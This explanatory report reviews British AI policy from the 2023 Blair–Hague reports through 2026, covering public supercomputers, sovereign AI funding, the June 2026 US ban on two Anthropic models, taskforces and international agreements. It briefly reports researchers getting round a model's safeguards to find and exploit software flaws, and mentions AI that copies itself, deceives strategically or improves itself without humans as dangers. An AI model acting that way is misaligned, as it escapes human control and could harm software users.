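Another objection, raised by the AI Now Institute, is that public spending on AI can strengthen the big technology companies that already supply the chips and cloud services. Britain's new public machines run on American chips, so much of the money leaves the country. Blair and Hague partly accepted the point about chips. They doubted it was wise to rely only on imports, and asked for an expert report within six months on whether to subsidise British chipmaking, even if the chips were not the most advanced.

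Britain's technology industry has complained instead that ministers have done too little. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reported the industry's warning that Britain could become dangerously dependent on foreign companies without a comprehensive sovereign strategy.

### What the government built

The AI Research Resource began with two machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge opened with 1,024 from Intel. Their combined total is more than double the review's 3,000, but only about a fifth of the 30,000 that Blair and Hague wanted. The gap in computing power is smaller, because each of Isambard's chips does roughly three times as many AI calculations a second as the older Nvidia chips that analysts believe OpenAI used for GPT-4. Isambard therefore matches about 16,000 of those older chips, and could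 probably train a model of GPT-4's size in a few months if no one else used it. Blair and Hague's forecast of what the state would have by 2026 was therefore about right, although the exascale machine it was based on does not yet exist.

In June 2025 Isambard-AI ranked eleventh in the Top 500 list of supercomputers, and it alone supplied a larger share of the list's total computing power than all of Britain's machines had in 2022.

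The exascale machine has had more setbacks. Rishi Sunak's government chose Edinburgh for it in October 2023. Labour shelved the £800 million project in August 2024, arguing that the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. EPCC, the Edinburgh University centre that will run the machine, reported in *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) that the frame of the building was complete by September 2026. The centre was still choosing a supplier that autumn, and the computer's full specification will depend on the purchase. EPCC (2026) expected the service to start in the first quarter of 2028, more than three and a half years after Blair and Hague's deadline.

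More public computing is planned. An AI Hardware Plan in June 2026 included £750 million for a national AI supercomputer. Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) described the funding as new money.

#### The 2025 plan

Labour's main statement on sovereign AI was the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, by Matt Clifford, the investor who chaired ARIA. It divided compute into three kinds: sovereign, which the public sector owns or allocates; domestic, which private companies run in Britain; and international, which Britain shares with partners. The plan is clearer than the *New National Purpose* reports, which didn't settle how much of each kind Britain needed.

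Clifford recommended expanding the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Over five years, that means doubling about every 14 months. If the computing power used in the largest training runs kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in the same time, so Britain could meet the target and still fall further behind the leading companies.

He also proposed a Sovereign AI Unit, which the government set up in 2025 with up to £500 million. It supports promising British AI companies, often by investing in them. A minority stake does not give ministers control of a company's models, and founders can still sell to a foreign buyer unless the government blocks the deal.

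#### The October 2026 plan

The latest package came with the autumn Budget, which put more than £700 million into AI safety and British technology firms, according to Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026). In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promised to reduce dependence on other countries. The package included another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund to invest in British companies, and money for chip design in Edinburgh. Most of the itemised spending was for security, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £130 million for two cyber defence projects and £165 million for protection against biological threats.

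The biological programme shows how hard it is to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Its centrepiece is an AI Biosecurity Lab. Announcing the lab, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain could not afford "to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to use their models.

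The government's purchasing has come closer to what the February report proposed. Blair and Hague wanted the state to be an early customer for untested British technology, as the Vaccine Taskforce was when it ordered vaccines before anyone knew they would work. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes a competition, opened in August 2026, for British AI start-ups to improve public services. The government has also awarded £146.8 million in contracts to three AI hardware developers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose systems will go into the AI Research Resource, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms*. None of this is a sovereign general-purpose model, and the start-ups may well build their products on American models.

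### The export controls of June 2026

The US Commerce Department showed what dependence could mean on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had unveiled only days before. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software flaws, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in America, including Anthropic's foreign staff, and the company withdrew both models from everyone.

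Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking Washington for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, warned that British companies building on American models would fall a step behind if such bans became frequent.

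The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that some "trusted" American firms regained access to Mythos first. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 30 June, after working with the US government on its concerns for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). British users had been without it for nearly three weeks. Mythos 5, the more powerful model, returned only for American organisations that the US government had approved.

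The episode supports the February argument about dependence, because a foreign government cut off a close ally at once and refused to make an exception. But the practical damage was probably small. Americans lost access too, the order named only two models, and few organisations could have come to rely on them within days.

It is less clear whether Blair and Hague's proposals would have helped. A research model that cost £1.5 million to train would have kept working, but could not have replaced Mythos. Public supercomputers could have run freely downloadable models as a backup, which may be the best argument for owning the machines. Putting an American company's model on a British server, as the June report suggested, might not have been enough, because the ban applied to foreign users wherever they were.

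British expertise also depended on Washington. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share them with the institute before release. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the administration had reversed its position by October.

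## How did the reports want government reorganised, and did they shape the Taskforce and the Bletchley summit?

The plan included money and machines, but Blair and Hague believed that Whitehall, Britain's central civil service, would waste both unless ministers changed how it took advice, hired people and approved spending.

### Experts at the centre

DSIT was two weeks old when the February report came out. Blair and Hague pointed out that other departments held many of the powers it would need. They proposed a science and technology unit spanning Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, similar to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. The unit would write one research strategy for the whole government, advise the prime minister directly, and use the prime minister's authority when a department could not make progress. An attempt to set up such a unit in 2021 had apparently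 stalled. In June they asked for a narrower version, a joint team between Number 10 and DSIT that would start with AI.

A more unusual idea was the "executive minister", an expert who would run a science programme because few MPs have the technical knowledge to do so. The biotech investor Kate Bingham had played a similar role at the Vaccine Taskforce. Executive ministers would answer to Parliament in the normal way but without the usual appointment to the House of Lords. That would be difficult, because ministers normally answer questions in the House they belong to, and Blair and Hague didn't explain how someone who belonged to neither would do so. Appointment through the Lords can also be quick. Within days of winning the 2024 election, Keir Starmer made Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, his science minister and gave him a peerage.

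The third proposal, an Advanced Procurement Agency, was meant to fix government procurement, whose rules Blair and Hague thought favoured established suppliers and discouraged risk. The agency would have less than 2 per cent of the procurement budget, and each of its managers would look for new technology in one area of public services. A manager might try a diagnostic tool in a single NHS trust, or an AI tutor in one classroom for a term. If the trial worked, the rest of government could buy the product.

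Air Street Press made a similar complaint in the notes for the June launch panel, saying that young defence companies compete for contracts worth a few million pounds while General Dynamics could waste more than £5 billion on the Ajax tank. But small trials have limits too, because a tool that worked in one NHS trust might fail in the next. By Blair and Hague's count, trusts had bought their electronic records from more than 60 vendors, whose systems often couldn't exchange data. The government has since acted as a first customer for British AI hardware, though not through an agency of this kind.

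### Replacing the advisers

Blair and Hague wanted ministers to dissolve the AI Council, a group of outside experts that had advised them since 2019, and take more advice from leading technology companies. They wrote that the official advisory bodies had overlooked the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until ChatGPT was headline news.

The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, eight days after the June report, and the government announced its end on 7 July. Blair and Hague's report probably didn't cause this. The UK government's *AI Council* (2023) explained that members' fixed terms of up to three years were running out, and that a white paper in March had already promised to review the council's role. Blair and Hague wanted a clear-out, but according to the council's minutes, *Artificial Intelligence Council* (2023), officials planned to replace it with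 a looser pool of advisers on technology in general and to invite the existing members to join.

The AI Council also had a partial defence. In a paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks, it recalled that in December 2022 it had urged the government to act on them. That was two months before the first Blair–Hague report, but just after the release of ChatGPT.

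Blair and Hague wanted to strengthen a second body, the Office for Artificial Intelligence, which handled AI policy. It would run war games and scenario exercises with every department, and regularly poll a panel of outside experts, as the University of Chicago does with economists. It would also warn departments about "inflexibility discounts", the savings from signing a long contract or buying equipment outright. The discounts are poor value if the technology is likely to change before the contract ends.

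Ministers did almost the opposite and merged the office into a new AI Policy Directorate in DSIT. UKAuthority reported their reason as being that AI had become central to the whole department's work. Some of the foresight work still went ahead in another form. By September 2023, DSIT had set up a central team to identify and monitor AI risks, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

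### A taskforce with no fixed mission

In spring 2023 the government created the Foundation Model Taskforce, with the Vaccine Taskforce as its template. Blair and Hague approved, but saw two important differences between the jobs. The Vaccine Taskforce knew from the start that it had to buy vaccines as soon as possible, whereas nobody could yet say what an AI taskforce should buy or build. The Vaccine Taskforce had also dealt mainly with laboratories and drug companies, while the new one would have to work with departments across Whitehall.

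They therefore proposed that the Taskforce work in two phases. In the first, it would explore while investing, then ask the prime minister to approve a list of priorities. In the second, it would pursue those priorities much as the Vaccine Taskforce had pursued vaccines, keeping some money for further exploration. Its chair would report directly to the prime minister and choose the team. The Treasury would not apply its normal business-case test. Blair and Hague also wanted more money for the Taskforce, because its £100 million was less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget.

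It is hard to shield a unit from Whitehall's procedures while asking it to change how departments work. A team buying vaccines could ignore most of the civil service, but a team that wants hospitals and job centres to use AI needs the cooperation of the people who run them. Blair and Hague admitted this would be a challenge and relied mostly on the prime minister's backing to overcome it.

The Taskforce got some of these freedoms. The technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair on 18 June, and the UK government promised him the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority" in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. He would report to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, an arrangement ministers had announced in April. DSIT kept control of the money. That September, UK Parliament published a ministerial statement saying that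 a senior DSIT official oversaw the Taskforce's civil servants and that DSIT's permanent secretary was its accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for spending.

There wasn't much of an exploratory phase either. By the time Hogarth arrived, Rishi Sunak had already made safety research the main priority.

### How people received the June report

Most of the press focused on the national laboratory. The Independent's *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI* quoted Macon-Cooney, the lead author, as saying "we're racing against time", and Times Higher Education focused on the plan to replace the Alan Turing Institute's AI work. Verdict, a technology news site, presented the report as a blow to Sunak and quoted Hague wondering whether Britain would regret spending £100 billion on a railway and only £1 billion on a supercomputer. Smith's (2023) *Tony Blair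 thinks AI will save Britain*, on the start-up news site Sifted, was more sceptical, and its headline added that Blair was "just not quite sure how it should work".

Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary, called the report "compelling" in a video message for *Global AI Governance*, a Chatham House discussion held two weeks after publication. She was unlikely to criticise it there, because the Tony Blair Institute was a partner in the event and Blair was on the panel. She didn't commit the government to any of the recommendations.

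On the day the report came out, Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, promised a "stronger" regulatory framework than the government's, but Verdict's coverage did not mention him endorsing the report. A Labour peer, Lord Browne, took up one of its proposals in a Lords debate on 24 July, asking whether the Taskforce should report directly to the prime minister to improve coordination across government (Hansard, 2023).

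#### Did it serve the AI companies?

This suspicion is understandable. Blair and Hague wanted ministers to listen more to the leading companies and to exchange staff with them for a year at a time. They thanked three DeepMind employees in the acknowledgements, and Microsoft was the other partner in the Chatham House event.

Air Street Press warned in its notes for the launch that it would not be the first time an industry with "deep pockets and big compliance teams" had pushed for more regulation. A government licence for AI models, for instance, would suit companies that compete with free, open-source ones. The warning was about the industry, and Air Street Press praised the report in the same notes.

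The report's recommendations were not what a company lobbyist would have written, though it is reasonable to ask how much influence the companies had. Large companies might have welcomed a say in the rules, but probably not a duty to open their code to Sentinel, report their biggest training runs and label the deepfakes their systems produced. Blair and Hague also wanted public money for an open-science model, and suggested that heavily automated industries might pay a levy to retrain workers. They thanked academics and three researchers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, among others.

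### Did the reports influence the government?

The order of events in 2023 rules out the simplest version of the claim.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 February | Blair and Hague publish the February report |
| March | The government announces an AI taskforce |
| 24 April | The Taskforce gets its first £100 million |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a global AI safety summit |
| 12 June | Sunak presents the £100 million as money for safety research |
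| 13 June | Blair and Hague publish the June report |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the Taskforce |
| 7 September | The government renames it the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 1–2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park |

The June report can't have given ministers the idea of a taskforce or a summit, because they had already announced both. The government's shift towards safety also came before the report. In April, its *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* had described a body that would build "sovereign" capability and start pilots in public services within six months, with safety as one aim among several. The day before the June report, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government" and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access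 to their models.

There were other reasons for the change. Sunak had met the heads of the three companies in May, and the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* mentioned that dozens of experts had warned a week earlier that AI could endanger humanity. In a Financial Times essay in April, two months before he became chair, Hogarth had called for a slowdown in the race to build superhuman AI.

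The February report is more likely to have influenced the Taskforce. In it, Blair and Hague asked the government to buy general-purpose AI from British firms for use in public services, and two months later the Taskforce had money for roughly that purpose. They also cited MIT research suggesting that widespread use of AI tools in research and development could triple productivity growth. The April announcement made almost the same claim, but about the whole economy. Whoever drafted it may have read the February report, or just the same research. But the AI Council had asked for action before either report, and the Vaccine Taskforce was an obvious model that both parties admired.

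#### The people involved

Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, had a much clearer role in the Taskforce and the summit than the reports did. In April the UK government named him as its adviser on developing the Taskforce. By September he was Sunak's representative for the summit and the Taskforce's vice-chair, responsible for connecting the two. He didn't write either report, but the February one quoted him on "infinite AI interns for everybody", and Phillips had helped to set up ARIA.

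Nitarshan Rajkumar is the most direct link between the February report and the government's AI work, because he helped to write the report and then entered government to work on AI. He presumably took its ideas with him, but his influence as an adviser would also have come from his other work and his own judgement. Hiring him doesn't show that ministers had accepted the report's recommendations.

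The people around the reports and the Taskforce were a small group who often talked to each other, so similar ideas are weak evidence of who had them first. Marc Warner, who runs the AI company Faculty, praised both the Taskforce and the summit in government press releases. Blair and Hague thanked him in the June report, and he sat on the AI Council that they wanted to abolish. Nathan Benaich, the investor behind Air Street Press, spoke at the June launch and wrote an annual report on AI with Hogarth.

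The best-documented influence was in Parliament. Lord Ravensdale, an engineer who sits as an independent peer, opened the July debate by calling for a research body that would develop regulation alongside its science. According to Hansard, he credited Blair and Hague with a similar idea. He also repeated, almost word for word, their warning that the planned supercomputer could train only one model of GPT-4's size, and used their figure for DeepMind's budget and their argument that Britain should fund such work properly or not at all. Most of his case came from the report, which had been published within the previous six weeks. The government didn't create the body he asked for.

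### From Bletchley to Manchester

The June report proposed international agreement at three levels. At the widest level, Blair and Hague wanted every country, including China, to agree on loose, non-binding principles. They reasoned that no government would want AI it couldn't control, and that the Chinese Communist Party had its own reasons for wanting controllable AI. Their model was the 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell. They hoped the nuclear powers would also promise to keep humans in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

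The second level was a UN framework or treaty limited to the most urgent dangers, such as autonomous weapons and the use of AI in laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens. Governments would also discuss banning some AI abilities outright, including copying itself without human help, deceiving people strategically, and impersonating real people without their permission. Blair and Hague had doubts about agents, AI systems that act on their own instead of helping a person to act, and thought highly capable ones might be too dangerous to allow.

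Britain had to choose a position between the American and European approaches to regulation. Blair and Hague recommended following American standards at first, while letting British companies have their models checked against EU rules so that they could export.

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 fits the first level well. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed it along with the EU. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to cooperate on research, but the declaration created no legal duties and banned nothing. On the summit's second day, a smaller group without China discussed testing models before release.

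China's presence is the only feature of the summit that the June report might have influenced. When Sunak announced the summit, the UK government stressed work with "likeminded allies", and it confirmed China's invitation only in September. But ministers had an obvious reason to invite China regardless of the report, because it was the second-largest AI power.

Andy Burnham went further on 30 November 2026, when he called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office listed four "guardrails":

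- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These are more specific than the Bletchley Declaration, especially on incidents and outside checks. The principle behind them is close to the goal Blair and Hague had described of preserving "human intent and authority". But they had found that goal in existing principles from the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO, so Burnham did not necessarily take it from Blair and Hague.

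Burnham's main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself with little or no human involvement. The 2023 list covered AI that copies itself but not AI that improves itself. Burnham did not ask for a list of banned abilities. He chose the G20 over the UN. The G20 is small enough to negotiate quickly and includes both America and China, but its agreements aren't legally binding, so for now his plan also belongs to Blair and Hague's first level.

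### The 2026 AI Taskforce and the end of DSIT

By then Burnham had reorganised the government's work on AI. On 21 July 2026 his new government announced that it would close DSIT and create another AI taskforce, as reported in MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Unlike the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had become the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the new taskforce would promote economic growth and the use of AI in public services. Safety testing stayed with the AI Security Institute. That November Burnham added a cabinet committee on AI, which he chaired.

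The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) again cited the Vaccine Taskforce as proof of what a unit with "clear accountability to the Prime Minister" could do. It credited the new unit's chair, Lord Vallance, with leading the vaccine effort, although Bingham had chaired it. Vallance reports directly to Burnham, as Blair and Hague had wanted the head of the 2023 taskforce to do. But the unit reports to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, and to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who leads the unit and attends cabinet. If they disagree with Vallance, it isn't clear whose instructions the staff should follow.

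The new taskforce belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Number 10 with the core of the Cabinet Office. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute was to move there too. This arrangement resembles the central unit in the February report, but Blair and Hague meant that unit to work alongside DSIT, whereas Burnham gave science to the business department and digital government to the culture department.

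Dunlop called this a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank. She accepted that DSIT had struggled for influence at first, but thought Burnham should have given it more backing. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, and this one came just as the department was becoming established. Raconteur cited industry estimates that the reorganisation could take six months. Downing Street argued that the change would tie technology more closely to economic growth.

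Dunlop's most practical objection was that the government's main team for developing AI tools is now in the culture department, outside Narayan's control. The team is part of the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's online services. She added that moving AI to the centre of government might not help, because the Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.
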